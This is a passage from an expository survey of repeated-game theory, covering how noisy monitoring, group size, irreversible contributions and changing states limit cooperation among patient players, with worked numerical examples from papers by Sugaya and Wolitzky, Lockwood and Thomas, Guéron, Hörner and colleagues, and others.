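| Brownian, cheating changes only the drift | The one-shot equilibrium |
| Brownian, cheating raises the variance | Arbitrarily close to efficiency |
| Brownian, cheating lowers the variance | More than the one-shot equilibrium, if it lowers it enough |

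Suppose that a careless fund manager, who neglects to control risks, has returns with a standard deviation 50 per cent higher than an honest manager's. Clients can punish any movement, up or down, of more than three of the honest manager's standard deviations. Such movements occur in 0.27 per cent of periods under an honest manager and 4.6 per cent under a careless one, a likelihood ratio of 17. If the limit is four standard deviations, the ratio is 121. These ratios hardly depend on the length of the period, because both managers' standard deviations shrink together as periods get shorter. By setting the limit far enough out, clients can make the manager's expected loss from undeserved punishments as small as they like.

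If good conduct raises the variance of results, as with researchers who try risky ideas, ordinary results are the ones that suggest cheating. The likelihood ratio can't be higher than the ratio of the two standard deviations. When that ratio is 3, the long-lived player loses at least half as much to undeserved punishments as cheating would gain, so the limit is never fully efficient.

The case in which actions change only the drift is a knife-edge, since even a small increase in variance from cheating makes the limit efficient. Little noise is needed to prevent cooperation in that case, though. Fudenberg and Levine let the standard deviation of a period's noise shrink in proportion to Δ^α, where Δ is the period length and Brownian motion has α = ½. For α between ½ and 1, the noise almost cancels out over a year when periods are short, so the yearly total alone would reveal how the player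 had behaved. Yet the best equilibrium still collapses to the one-shot outcome as periods shorten, because the effect of cheating within a single period vanishes relative to the noise.

Their results about variance assume that players see only the total movement at the end of each period. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out that anyone who could watch the whole path of a Brownian signal, even briefly, could measure its variance precisely. In *Repeated Games with Frequent Signals*, Fudenberg and Levine add that different sequences of short periods can lead to what looks like the same continuous signal in the limit, yet have very different equilibria.

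### How much patience a noisy signal requires

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, bring these cases under one rule. They measure how easy a deviation is to detect by taking the proportional change it causes in the probability of each signal, squaring it, and averaging over the signals that occur when nobody deviates. Statisticians call this number the χ²-divergence. In the earlier inspector example, shirking raises the probability of a fault from 0.1 to 0.4, or by 300 per cent, and lowers that of no fault by a third, so the detectability is

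0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (1/3)² = 1.

For the weak inspector, who finds faults with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11, it is 0.0011, or 900 times smaller. This accounts for the gap between the discount factors the two inspectors required on the disc, 0.997 and 0.999996. For the weak inspector, 1 − δ also had to be several hundred times smaller.

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any Nash equilibrium, a player's average gain from a deviation satisfies

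gain ≤ √(δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff).

To deter a deviation, a player's continuation value has to vary with the signal, and it has to vary more if the signal is poor. This variation has to come from later payoffs, which must vary enough, and soon enough for a player who discounts them to care. A group could concentrate its incentives on one date, but its incentives at other dates would then be weaker. Earlier bounds were derived for one history at a time and missed this constraint, so they allowed incentives of order 1/(1 − δ), where the true limit is of order 1/√(1 − δ).

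If detectability is much smaller than 1 − δ, the players must behave almost as they would in a one-shot equilibrium. This holds for both public and private signals, even if a neutral mediator collects all the signals and advises everyone. If detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, a folk theorem holds for payoffs above those of one-shot equilibria. Sugaya and Wolitzky assume for this second result that signals are public, that each player is monitored separately, and that no signal is too rare relative to 1 − δ.

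Shortening the period reduces detectability and 1 − δ in the same proportion, so their ratio stays at a level set by the discount rate. Games with frequent actions therefore fall between the two results, where the outcome depends on details such as whether information arrives in jumps.

The same method gives a bound on how fast payoffs can approach efficiency as players become more patient. With a fixed noisy signal, the distance between the equilibrium payoffs and the edge of the feasible set shrinks roughly in proportion to √(1 − δ), so halving the distance requires making 1 − δ about four times smaller. Economists already knew that PPE achieve this rate. Sugaya and Wolitzky showed that private strategies and private signals can't do noticeably better.

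These results let players choose strategies to fit one particular discount factor. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* imposes a stricter requirement. Under it, if players' signals are private and independent of each other given their actions, the players play the one-shot equilibrium in every round in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma.

### A thousand people and a meadow

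David Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow they shared, but a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the others. The 1994 theorem has no such limit, since its conditions on signals can hold for a group of any size.

In *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018) reach Hume's conclusion for players with a fixed discount factor. They use differential privacy, a condition that computer scientists devised to protect people whose records are in a database. Under this condition, changing one person's record can change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance γ. In a repeated game, the players' actions take the place of the records. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0, for example, a signal that has a probability of 10 per cent when everyone works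 can have a probability of at most 10.1 per cent when one person shirks.

If ε and γ are small enough for the given discount factor, any equilibrium consists of approximate one-shot equilibria in every period. In large groups where no single person has much effect on anyone else, many natural signals meet the condition, with ε and γ going to zero as the group grows. Similar limit results date back to 1980, but the earlier ones covered only public equilibria. Pai and colleagues include private signals and quantify how much noise rules out a given level of cooperation.

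A fixed discount factor leaves open what happens if members of larger groups are also more patient. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, the working paper behind their 2026 article, let the number of players N, the discount factor and the signals all vary together. Each person's action leads to an individual outcome with some unavoidable error, and the signals depend only on these outcomes. They measure the signals by their channel capacity C, the most that observing them can be expected to reduce uncertainty about the outcomes. If

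(1 − δ)N/C

is large, every Nash equilibrium gives payoffs consistent with nearly short-sighted behaviour. What matters is therefore the discount rate relative to the information available per person.

A signal with 1,000 possible values has a capacity of at most 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, however many people it covers. If a group relies on one such signal, like a market price or the pollution level of a lake, 1 − δ must shrink at least as fast as the group grows. On a website that rates every seller separately, capacity grows with the number of sellers, so large size is not an obstacle in itself.

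This result depends on errors in individual outcomes. Without them, an alarm with only two values could keep a group of any size working if it sounded exactly when somebody shirked. The result also concerns the average member. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, a single signal about the seller is enough to deter cheating.

### Inspecting a few, or punishing everyone

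Sugaya and Wolitzky show that their condition is nearly as weak as it could be. Suppose that in every period the group draws M of its N members at random and publicly reveals their outcomes. If (1 − δ)N log N/M is small, a folk theorem holds for payoffs above those of one-shot equilibria. The capacity of such inspections is proportional to M, so this condition differs from the impossibility condition only by the factor log N. That factor arises because their equilibrium must change course whenever any one member has an extraordinary run of good or bad luck, which is more likely to happen in a larger group.

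The proof rewards and punishes members individually. The stricter conditions for collective punishment apply to every equilibrium whose continuation values all lie on a line. Such an equilibrium can provide real incentives only if 1 − δ shrinks almost exponentially with the size of the group, even if everyone can see every individual outcome.

Extending the inspector example to a group shows the difference. Each member gets 2 a year if all work and 0 if none do, and can gain 1 by shirking. An inspected member is found at fault with probability 0.1 after working and 0.4 after shirking. In the third column of the table, the inspector checks everybody every year, and the group stops working for good if the number of faults reaches the level in the second column. Each level is the lowest that leaves every member a payoff of at least 1. In the last column, the inspector checks only ten randomly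 chosen members a year, and anyone found at fault must pay the others a fine, or cooperation ends.

| Members | Faults that end cooperation | Largest 1 − δ with collective punishment | Largest 1 − δ with individual fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.014 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.00000002 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 40 | 0.000000000000003 | 0.06 |

A hundred honest members have 10 faults a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3. One shirker adds only 0.3 of a fault, so only an extreme number of faults is strong evidence that someone shirked. The group has to wait for 40 faults, ten standard deviations above the average, before carrying out its threat. That many faults is so unlikely, with or without a shirker, that the threat deters only extremely patient members. With fines, each member is inspected less often as the group grows, so the fine rises, but only in proportion to N, reaching 33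 in a group of 100. Members still keep their full 2 on average.

Large organisations seem to rely on monitoring and punishing members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite the federation of maple syrup producers in Quebec, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales, and those who break the rules can face searches, fines and the loss of their syrup or even their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky know of no evidence that the producers comply for fear of a price war.

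The arithmetic behind the third column also applies to firms that react quickly. When a group punishes everyone after an extreme result, the penalty it needs grows exponentially with the variance of the noise. Shortening the period length Δ raises the variance of the noise in a one-period average in proportion to 1/Δ, so the penalty needed grows exponentially in 1/Δ. The largest penalty that players can threaten, measured in one period's payoffs, grows only in proportion to 1/Δ. When periods are short enough, that penalty is too small, and for symmetric equilibria this gives the same impossibility that Sannikov and Skrzypacz found for cartels.

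## Contributions that cannot be withdrawn, 1991 to 2020

Partners in a repeated game can punish each other by no longer contributing, but this threat is weaker when past contributions last. If two towns on the same river are building a flood wall together, one can stop building to punish the other, but it cannot take away the protection the other already has. Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, mention disarming, scrapping fishing boats and installing cleaner machinery as other steps that are costly or impossible to reverse.

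When contributions cannot be withdrawn, nobody can cheat by taking back what they have put in, but nobody can punish a cheat that way either. The only threat left is to contribute nothing more. The towns therefore cannot pay for the whole wall at once, because neither would have anything left to withhold if the other failed to pay. They have to contribute in instalments, with each instalment rewarded by the next. Economists call this gradualism, and Lockwood and Thomas think that Thomas Schelling may have been the first to describe it, in 1960.

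### Each instalment rewards the last

Suppose the full wall costs 100 and every 1 spent on it gives each town protection with a present value of 0.6. A town that spends 1 loses 0.4, but the two towns together gain 0.2. If both paid 50 immediately, each would gain 10. But a town that kept its 50 would still get protection worth 30 from the other's half, so both paying immediately is not an equilibrium.

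The towns now contribute in rounds, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and both stop for good if either misses an instalment. A town that skips an instalment saves 0.4 for every 1 it holds back. It loses the other town's next instalment, which is worth 0.6 for every 1 spent, or 0.54 after discounting for the one-round delay. Later instalments don't affect the comparison, because in the next round the town will again be indifferent between paying and stopping. The next instalment must therefore be at least 0.4/0.54, or 74 per cent, of the current one. The best plan uses exactly this ratio, since that allows the largest payments early on. Each town pays 13.0, then 9.6, then 7.1, and has paid 47.5 after ten rounds, with the wall always getting closer to completion but never finished.

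In a 2000 article, Marx and Matthews constructed this equilibrium and showed that it is nearly efficient when the players hardly discount the future. Lockwood and Thomas proved, for two players, that no symmetric equilibrium is better at any δ above a critical value, which is 2/3 in the example. No asymmetric equilibrium gives the pair a higher total either. Each town gains 7.8 at δ = 0.9 and 9.8 at δ = 0.99, approaching the efficient 10 as δ goes to 1. When δ is 2/3 or less, the towns build nothing, because each instalment would have to be at least as large as the last, and the wall can use only a limited total.

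These results cover subgame perfect equilibria in which the players do not randomise. According to Lockwood and Thomas, Marx and Matthews's results also hold for larger groups and when players see only the total, not who contributed what. If the total falls short, everyone stops contributing, whoever is responsible. No shortfall occurs in equilibrium, so this joint punishment does not reduce the players' payoffs, unlike in the partnerships with noisy accounts.

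The order of moves can also matter. In Admati and Perry's 1991 model, which started this literature, two players take turns contributing. Lockwood and Thomas report that nobody contributes in this model if neither player would be willing to complete the project alone, even when completing it would benefit them jointly. This result may not hold if both can contribute at the same time. But in Lockwood and Thomas's own model with constant returns, patient players who take turns can get almost as much as players who move together.

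### The last step

The towns never finish the wall because no later payment would follow to reward the last one. Marx and Matthews also allow for a bonus on completion. Suppose that a finished wall keeps out the worst floods and so gives each town an extra 2. Once 5 or less remains to be spent, a town is willing to finish the wall alone, because spending 5 gives it protection worth 3 plus the bonus of 2. The last payment then needs no reward from the other town. A bonus can also make the towns contribute when the number of rounds is fixed. Without one, nobody pays in the last round, so nobody has a reason to pay in the round before, and so on back to the first.

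But the bonus has to go to someone who can trigger it. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player benefits only from the other's contributions, and this benefit jumps by a large amount when those contributions reach 1. A player who completed their share would trigger only the other player's jump, so neither player completes theirs. As δ goes to 1, their average payoffs approach 0.5, although each could get 1.5 if both completed their shares.

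Even without a bonus, the wall has a helpful feature: each 1 spent is worth the same right up to the goal and nothing beyond it, so the graph of benefits has a kink there. Many kinds of cooperation instead become less worthwhile little by little. In another example from Lockwood and Thomas, each player chooses a level of cooperation c that can only rise. In every period a player gets the other's level minus half the square of their own,

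cⱼ − cᵢ²/2.

The best common level is 1, which gives each player 0.5 a period. Suppose both have reached 0.95 and consider a further step of 0.01. Each player would receive 0.01 in benefits and bear a cost of 0.00955, for a net gain of only 0.00045 a period. A player who skipped the step while the other took it would save 0.00955, about 21 times as much. Closer to 1, the joint gain from another step vanishes relative to the size of the step (it is second-order), while the saving that tempts a player to skip it stays roughly proportional to the step (first-order).

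The rule for instalments limits how far contributions can rise. When contributions are at level c, a small step costs c per unit, and the other player's next step is worth δ per unit today, so the next step must be c/δ times as large as the current one. The steps can shrink as long as c is below δ. Past δ, each step would have to be larger than the last, and contributions would soon exceed 1. Contributions in the best equilibrium therefore approach δ without exceeding it. At δ = 0.8, they start at 0.4, rise to 0.5 and then 0.556, and slowly approach 0.8.

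So for smooth payoffs, cooperation stays below the efficient level at every δ below 1. In this example, the normalised payoff is δ/2, so it rises with patience, from 0.4 at δ = 0.8 to 0.495 at δ = 0.99, compared with the efficient 0.5. Lockwood and Thomas prove that payoffs approach the efficient level as δ approaches 1, in both the smooth and kinked cases. The same happens if the players' discount rate stays fixed and the time between their moves shrinks to zero.

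Making contributions slightly reversible would help the players. A player who cheats would gain more, since they could take something back, but the other player could also punish them more harshly. Lockwood and Thomas found that the harsher punishment outweighs the extra gain when the reversible part is small. If the players are patient enough, any reversibility lets them cooperate fully right away.

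### A little noise

All these equilibria depend on the players seeing contributions exactly. In *Failure of gradualism under imperfect monitoring*, Guéron (2015) studied two players who contribute to a public project over infinitely many periods and can never reduce their contributions. In any single period, each player does best by contributing nothing, whatever the other does, although both would gain if both contributed. With perfect monitoring, they can cooperate by raising their contributions gradually. Guéron proved that an arbitrarily small amount of smooth noise in the monitoring makes this impossible, and the players never contribute anything.

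A simple argument about the flood wall illustrates why, though it is not Guéron's proof. Suppose the wall costs 100, and after each round a public report gives each town's total spending with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. Consider any perfect public equilibrium without randomisation in which the highest total the towns ever reach, or come arbitrarily close to, is 80.

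Their payments must therefore bring the total to within 0.1 of 80 in some round. After a town pays in that round, the other town will add at most 0.1, whatever the reports show, and this is worth at most 0.06 to the first town. Suppose the first town secretly holds back 0.01 of its payment until the next round. At δ = 0.9, the delay saves it 0.0004. The report will be a little lower on average, but with errors this large, a shortfall of 0.01 raises the probability of any punishment by at most 0.4 percentage points. The expected loss is at most 0.9 × 0.004 × 0.06, or about 0.0002, so the town gains by holding back. The towns would therefore never have brought the total that close to 80, and 80 cannot be the highest total. The same reasoning rules out every other number above zero.

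Neither more accurate reports nor more patience would solve the towns' problem. With the original error, the towns are certain to hold back once the total is within about 0.19 of its supposed maximum. Making the reports a hundred times as accurate would shrink that distance to about 0.002, as would raising δ from 0.9 to 0.999. The argument holds for any positive distance, and the distance is positive at every δ below 1.

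When the towns can see each other's spending exactly, they can end all cooperation over a missing cent, so they can enforce instalments that shrink without limit. Noise hides small shortfalls only if it is smooth, meaning that a slightly smaller payment only slightly changes the probabilities of what the other town sees. A report that was exactly right 99 times in 100 and wildly wrong otherwise would not be smooth in this sense, because it would nearly always reveal even a missing cent.

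The reports in this example show which town fell short, so the failure does not come from a lack of identifiability. The 1994 folk theorem implies that patient partners in a repeated game with separate reports on each partner could come close to efficiency. Those partners always have a whole future of cooperation to promise each other, whereas the towns have less to promise after every payment, until what remains is too small to outweigh the noise.

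Guéron (2019), in *Repeated Games with Asymptotically Finite Horizon and Imperfect Public Monitoring*, found the same collapse of cooperation in games without a lasting stock. In these games the discount factor falls towards zero over time, so the players care less and less about the next period. They can cooperate if they observe each other perfectly, but with any smooth noise they play the one-shot equilibrium in every period. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Irreversibility and Monitoring in Dynamic Games*, found in the laboratory that irreversibility and imperfect monitoring each led to inefficient outcomes.

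### Teams with a finishing line

The argument against the towns fails if a town gains more from making the last contribution than it gives up. With the completion bonus of 2, a town that can finish the wall by contributing less than 5 would rather do so than leave it unfinished, whatever the reports show. Contributions can then accumulate towards a goal without anyone having to detect and punish shirking.

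George Georgiadis analysed teams of this kind in 2015. In his model, the members' combined effort moves a project forward, Brownian shocks push it forward or back, and each member receives a lump sum when the project is finished. Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya (2020), in *Uncertainty-driven cooperation*, explain that effort at different times is complementary in such models because work done today brings the reward closer, which encourages everyone to work harder tomorrow.

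Suppose two partners work on a project without shocks that starts 50 units from the finish. Each gets 100 on completion, and working at rate a costs a partner a²/2 per unit of time. In a symmetric Markov equilibrium, effort depends only on the distance left. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, each partner works at a rate of 0.97 at the start and 1.63 just before the finish. Because the partners still free-ride, both rates are below the efficient ones, which are 1.83 and 2.83. The table compares their payoffs at different discount rates.

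| Discount rate | Each partner's payoff in the Markov equilibrium | Efficient payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 35 | 42 |
| 1% | 63 | 68 |
| 0.04% | 92 | 93 |

Patience helps here because patient partners lose little by waiting. They can spread the work thinly over a long time, which makes it easier, so free-riding does them little harm. They need to see only how far the project has come and don't have to infer each other's effort.

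Noise can even help by removing bad equilibria. In *Gradual Adjustment and Equilibrium Uniqueness under Noisy Monitoring*, Iijima and Kasahara (2016) study games with a deadline in which players take costly actions to move a publicly observed state. The state is subject to Brownian shocks, and its final value affects everyone's payoff. One-shot versions of such games can have several equilibria. For example, if a project is worthwhile only when both partners contribute, there may be one equilibrium in which both contribute and another in which neither does because each expects the other not to. For a general class of final payoffs, they found that the game with gradual adjustment and noise has only one equilibrium. In their model of team production, this equilibrium leads to an efficient outcome as the frictions vanish.

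This does not contradict Guéron's theorem. In his game, not contributing is dominant in any single period, so players contribute only because of how they expect the other player to respond, and noise destroys the link between contribution and response. A team with several one-shot equilibria, including an efficient one, can sustain good behaviour without such a response, provided it has a way to settle on the right equilibrium. Iijima and Kasahara also let frictions vanish while holding the deadline fixed, rather than letting players become more patient.

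### Working to keep a partner hopeful

In Guéron's game, players learn only about each other's contributions from the noisy signal. In the model of Cetemen and colleagues, they also learn about the project's quality, which gives them a new reason to work. A team has until a fixed date T to work on a project of unknown quality. Output is quality multiplied by total effort, so effort is worth more if the project is good. The members share the output at the end in fixed proportions and do not discount the future. Each member's effort is hidden, but all see a running measure of progress that rises with quality and effort and is subject to Brownian noise.

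A member who secretly works harder improves this measure. The others attribute the improvement to quality, become more optimistic, and work harder themselves, which benefits the first member. Everyone has this incentive and knows that the others do too, so in equilibrium they correctly allow for the extra effort when they interpret the results. But a member who stopped making the extra effort would discourage the others, so all of them keep working harder than they otherwise would.

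The effect is limited because when a member makes colleagues too optimistic, they also expect more from that member, who knows their optimism is excessive and falls short of their expectations. Their disappointment gradually reduces their optimism. Cetemen et al. call this the ratchet effect.

The game has only one Nash equilibrium, in which each member's effort is proportional to their current estimate of quality. For two identical partners who share the output equally and pay a²/2 for effort a, the efficient proportion is 1. Letting feedback become continuous, the equilibrium proportion ξ at time t satisfies

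ξ/(1 − ξ) = ((ν + ηT)/(ν + ηt))^κ.

Here ν is the precision of the partners' initial belief, η is the precision of the feedback, and κ measures how strongly the feedback responds to effort. In the table, ν and η are both 1.

| | ξ at the start | ξ halfway | ξ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality known in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| κ = 1, two years | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| κ = 1, twenty years | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
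| κ = 10, two years | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

If the partners know the quality, each does half the efficient work, as someone who keeps half the output would. Uncertainty raises effort, most of all early on, when beliefs are easy to change and a partner has a long time left to respond. If the partners could see each other's effort, they could no longer influence each other's beliefs and would return to 0.50, so hidden effort is an advantage here.

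The partners do not discount, so patience cannot vary here, and the nearest equivalent is a longer project. A longer project raises effort at the start but not in the final stretch, when little time is left to encourage anyone. With κ = 1, the average of ξ over the whole project rises only to about 0.69 as the project gets longer. Stronger feedback is more effective. Cetemen and colleagues show that as κ grows, effort approaches the efficient level at every moment before the end, provided each member's share of the output is proportional to 1/c, where c measures how burdensome that member finds effort.

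With equal shares, a member who finds effort hard can even work too much. This can happen when a colleague finds effort easy and so responds strongly to good news, which makes encouraging that colleague especially rewarding. If the two members have effort costs of 1 and 0.6, giving them three eighths and five eighths of the output, respectively, removes the excess effort.

A manager who wants more output can also withhold feedback for a while. Suppose the two identical partners, with κ = 10, see one report after the first year and none in the second. A partner who made the report look better would benefit from the other's optimism for the whole second year, because no later results would correct it. Both therefore work at 1.75 times their estimate of quality in the first year and 0.5 times in the second. Their average effort is above the efficient level, whereas with continuous feedback it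 would be slightly below. Late reports also help in Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom's partnerships, but for a different reason. Here they help because a partner's early effort has a longer effect on what the other believes.

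## Folk theorems for games whose state changes, since 1995

A flood wall only gets higher, and each payment leaves the towns with less to promise each other. Many other states can move back and forth, as when demand recovers after a slump or a firm wins back a lead it had lost. In games with such states, patient players can again come close to any feasible payoffs above the minmax, if the conditions below hold.

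Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games, in which the state can change from one period to the next, in 1953. In each period the players see the state and choose their actions. The state and actions together determine the players' payoffs and the probability of each possible state in the next period. A repeated game is a stochastic game with only one state.

### A job that changes hands

In *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* (2011), Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues proved one of the main theorems for hidden effort. One of their examples can be read as a business that two partners run in turns. The state is which partner is the manager this year. The manager works or shirks, and the other partner has nothing to do.

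| | Manager's payoff | Other partner's payoff | Chance that the manager keeps the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager works** | 0 | 3 | 90% |
| **Manager shirks** | 1 | 1 | 10% |

The two partners together get 3 a year when the manager works and only 2 when the manager shirks. If the manager always works, each partner is in charge half the time and gets 1.5 a year on average.

A manager who shirks gains an extra 1 today and probably also gets rid of the job, which a hard-working manager would keep for ten years on average. For very patient partners who both always work, being out of the job rather than in it is worth 15 in total. Shirking raises the chance of a handover by 0.8, so the manager gains 1 + 0.8 × 15 = 13 from it.

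Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, proved a folk theorem for stochastic games in which players observe each other's actions, even though, as Dutta noted, players have a much richer set of deviations in stochastic games than in repeated games. According to the summary in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs* (Renault and Ziliotto, 2018), the theorem requires that, in the limit as δ goes to 1, neither the feasible payoffs nor the players' minmax payoffs depend on the starting state, and the feasible payoffs have full dimension.

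If the two partners could see each other's effort, they could threaten to shirk forever after any deviation, which would leave each with 1 a year. That threat is enough to deter deviations once δ reaches 0.91.

The next table shows why the starting state stops mattering. It gives partner 1's normalised payoff when both always work.

| δ | Partner 1 starts as manager | Partner 2 starts as manager |
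|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 2.04 |
| 0.99 | 1.43 | 1.57 |
| 0.999 | 1.49 | 1.51 |

Starting outside the job is worth at most 15 in total, however patient the partners are. Each partner's future is worth about 150 at δ = 0.99 and 1,500 at δ = 0.999, so the initial advantage becomes negligible as patience grows. This also matters for incentives, because otherwise a player might escape punishment by steering the game into a favourable state.

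This independence holds if the game is irreducible, meaning that no player can prevent play from reaching any state from any other. The partners' game is irreducible because the job eventually changes hands whether the manager works or shirks.

### Effort that only the state reveals

Hörner and colleagues extended Dutta's theorem to hidden actions, and *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto 2010) did so independently. Both articles were published in 2011; 2010 is the year of the second one's working paper. The two results require rank conditions like those of 1994, which let players tell one person's deviation from another's.

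Fudenberg and Yamamoto show why treating each state as a separate repeated game, with its own record of good and bad results, fails when actions affect the state. Suppose a firm can earn 1 this year and nothing next year, or nothing this year and 3 next year, and then faces the same choice again. If it counted only its earnings in the years when it has a choice, it would take the 1, but waiting for the 3 is better whenever δ is above 1/3.

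Fudenberg and Yamamoto instead follow the game until it returns to its current state. Until then, the players' actions depend only on the state. When the game returns, their continuation values change according to the signals that have appeared in the meantime. The method resembles Radner's reviews, except that the length of each review is random. Because the game is irreducible, no player can put off the return forever, so the reward or penalty arrives soon enough to influence today's choice.

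The rank conditions of Hörner and colleagues are weaker because they also count the next state as a signal. In their example, the only signal is who is in charge. It provides information about effort because a manager who works keeps the job with probability 0.9, while one who shirks keeps it with probability 0.1. This is enough for the folk theorem, so patient partners can get close to 1.5 each. If the two probabilities were equal, the partners would have no signal of the manager's effort, so both would always shirk and the only PPE payoff would be 1 each.

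### Adding up around a loop

Hörner and colleagues also adapted Fudenberg and Levine's linear programme. In the original, each signal changes the players' continuation values, and the weighted sum of these changes must never be positive. In a stochastic game, the changes depend on the signal, the current state and the next state. The adapted programme requires payoffs to be the same from every starting state, and no player may gain by deviating in any state.

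The old limit, which bans positive changes, would be too strict here. In an example that Fudenberg and Yamamoto also use, a single player's payoff alternates between 1 and 0 whatever they do, so the long-run average is ½. To get from today's payoff to that average, the programme has to subtract ½ in the good state and add ½ in the bad one, and the old limit would rule out the addition. Hörner and colleagues therefore apply the limit to loops. Whenever the game leaves a state and comes back to it, the weighted changes along the way may not add up to more than zero.

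The partners' game has three basic loops: partner 1 stays in charge, partner 2 stays in charge, or the job passes to the other partner and back. Give both partners equal weight and let the manager's continuation value, measured in today's payoffs, change by +1.625 on keeping the job and by +0.375 on losing it. The other partner's changes by the same amounts with a minus sign. A manager then gets

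0 + 0.9 × 1.625 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 1.5 by working, and

1 + 0.1 × 1.625 + 0.9 × 0.375 = 1.5 by shirking.

The manager is therefore willing to work, and the other partner gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. The changes sum to zero around every loop, so the partners lose nothing and the score is the full 3. In effect, the manager earns a claim on the other partner for each year of keeping the job. As in the repeated partnership, patient partners can settle these claims with small shifts in future payoffs.

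The programme itself does not assume irreducibility. If the set of payoffs it leaves has full dimension, that set contains exactly the payoffs that patient players can support from every starting state. When the limit set of equilibrium payoffs is the same from every state, the two sets are equal.

It can also measure how much is lost when the folk theorem fails. Hörner and colleagues apply it to two political parties that alternate in power. Each year, households decide whether to produce, and the governing party either takes an agreed tax or confiscates everything. Nobody observes the party's choice directly, but a party that keeps to the tax is more likely to stay in power. Suppose that households produce 1 at a cost of 0.2, the tax is 0.5, and a party that confiscates stays in power with probability 0.1. Households produce if they expect the party to keep to the tax at least 40 per cent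 of the time, and the parties could then get 0.4 each on average.

| Chance of staying in power after keeping to the tax | Highest equal payoff for very patient parties |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 |
| 70% | 0.25 |
| 55% | 0 |

In the model each household acts only once, like the firm's one-time customers, so no future payoff can compensate it for a confiscation. The parties will keep to the tax some of the time only if confiscating lowers their later payoffs. The signal of who stays in power is too weak to achieve this without large losses, and greater patience does not improve the signal.

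### A handover for good

A state is absorbing if the game can never leave it. Fudenberg and Yamamoto point out that any one-period game is also the first period of a stochastic game with two states, the second of which is absorbing. If nothing happens in the second state, the players behave in the first as they would in the one-period game, whatever their discount factor.

The loss from a single period becomes negligible beside an infinite future, but an absorbing state can cause lasting losses. Two changes to the partners' game illustrate this. Partner 1, who starts in charge, is now certain to keep the job by working but has only a 0.1 chance of keeping it by shirking. Once partner 2 takes over, partner 1 never gets the job back.

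The partners could still get about 1.5 each. At δ = 0.99, they would do so if partner 1 worked for 69 years and then handed over to partner 2, who worked forever. But once partner 2 is in charge, partner 1 makes no more decisions and so cannot reward work or punish shirking. Partner 2 therefore always shirks, and each gets 1 a year from then on. Partner 1 foresees this and shirks from the start, because working today would bring 0 and partner 1 could expect at most 1 a year after that. The partners get 1 each at every δ, a third less than they could have had.

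Monitoring is not the problem here, and seeing every action would not help. If the job changes hands, partner 2 now knows that partner 1 shirked, whereas in the original game a handover was only evidence of shirking. The partners can get close to 1.5 in the original game because the job comes back, so each will eventually need the other's effort again.

A game that is not irreducible can still have efficient equilibria. Suppose that working gives a permanent partner 2 a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged. Partner 2 then works without any promise or threat, and partner 1 shirks to hand over as soon as possible. After the handover they produce a total of 4.5 a year, the most possible in any year. Similarly, the flood wall's height never falls, yet patient towns that see each other's payments come close to efficiency. The theorem of Hörner and colleagues does not require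 irreducibility either, if the limit payoffs are the same from every starting state. They mention games in which players take turns to move and the last action is part of the state. A player can keep such a game out of some states by never choosing certain actions, but the limit payoffs are still the same from every state. Showing that patient players cannot reach efficiency therefore requires bounding their equilibrium payoffs directly, as in the permanent handover.

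### States that outlast patience

In the theorems so far, δ goes to 1 while the chance that the state changes in any period stays fixed. Hörner and colleagues warn against reading this as periods getting shorter. Shorter periods would also lower the chance of a change in each period. For example, a job that lasts ten years on average is far less likely to change hands in a given day than in a given year.

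*A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) lets the period shrink while the yearly discount rate and the yearly rate at which the state changes stay fixed. The starting state then still matters. For example, if the partners have a discount rate of 10 per cent and a manager who works keeps the job for ten years on average, whoever starts as manager gets 1 and the other gets 2, even if they choose their efforts every minute.

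Pęski and Wiseman therefore define a separate set of payoffs for each state. Each payoff in a set must combine what players do in the current state with a payoff from the relevant set after the state changes. Each player must also get at least their minmax payoff, calculated assuming that punishment can lead only to payoffs in these sets. This excludes threats that nobody would carry out after the state changes. Because the sets depend on one another, they must satisfy the requirements together, much like a self-generating set.

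These sets contain every payoff that PPE can approach as periods shrink. For almost all games with finitely many states and sets of full dimension, players can approach every payoff in the sets if the signals meet the 1994 conditions in each state. This folk theorem allows absorbing states, such as when the first firm to make a breakthrough captures a market permanently.

One of their examples falls outside "almost all". In state 1 only player 1 can make an effort, which costs 1 and gives player 2 a benefit of 2, and in state 2 the roles are reversed. The state changes at a rate equal to the discount rate, so at 5 per cent it lasts 20 years on average. Because early years count for more, the current state has a weight of two thirds and the other state one third. If both always make the effort, the player who has to start gets

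⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 2 = 0.

This is what the player would get by doing nothing. With periods of any positive length, the payoff is slightly below zero because the costs come before the benefits. Pęski and Wiseman prove that neither player ever makes an effort in any PPE, however well they observe each other.

A lower discount rate helps these players, but shorter periods do not. At 2.5 per cent, with the state still lasting 20 years, the weights become three fifths and two fifths. The player who starts then gets 0.2, so the threat to stop is enough to sustain the effort if the players can see each other's actions and the periods are sufficiently short. At the original discount rate, a benefit even slightly above 2 also removes the obstacle.

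### When nobody is sure of the state

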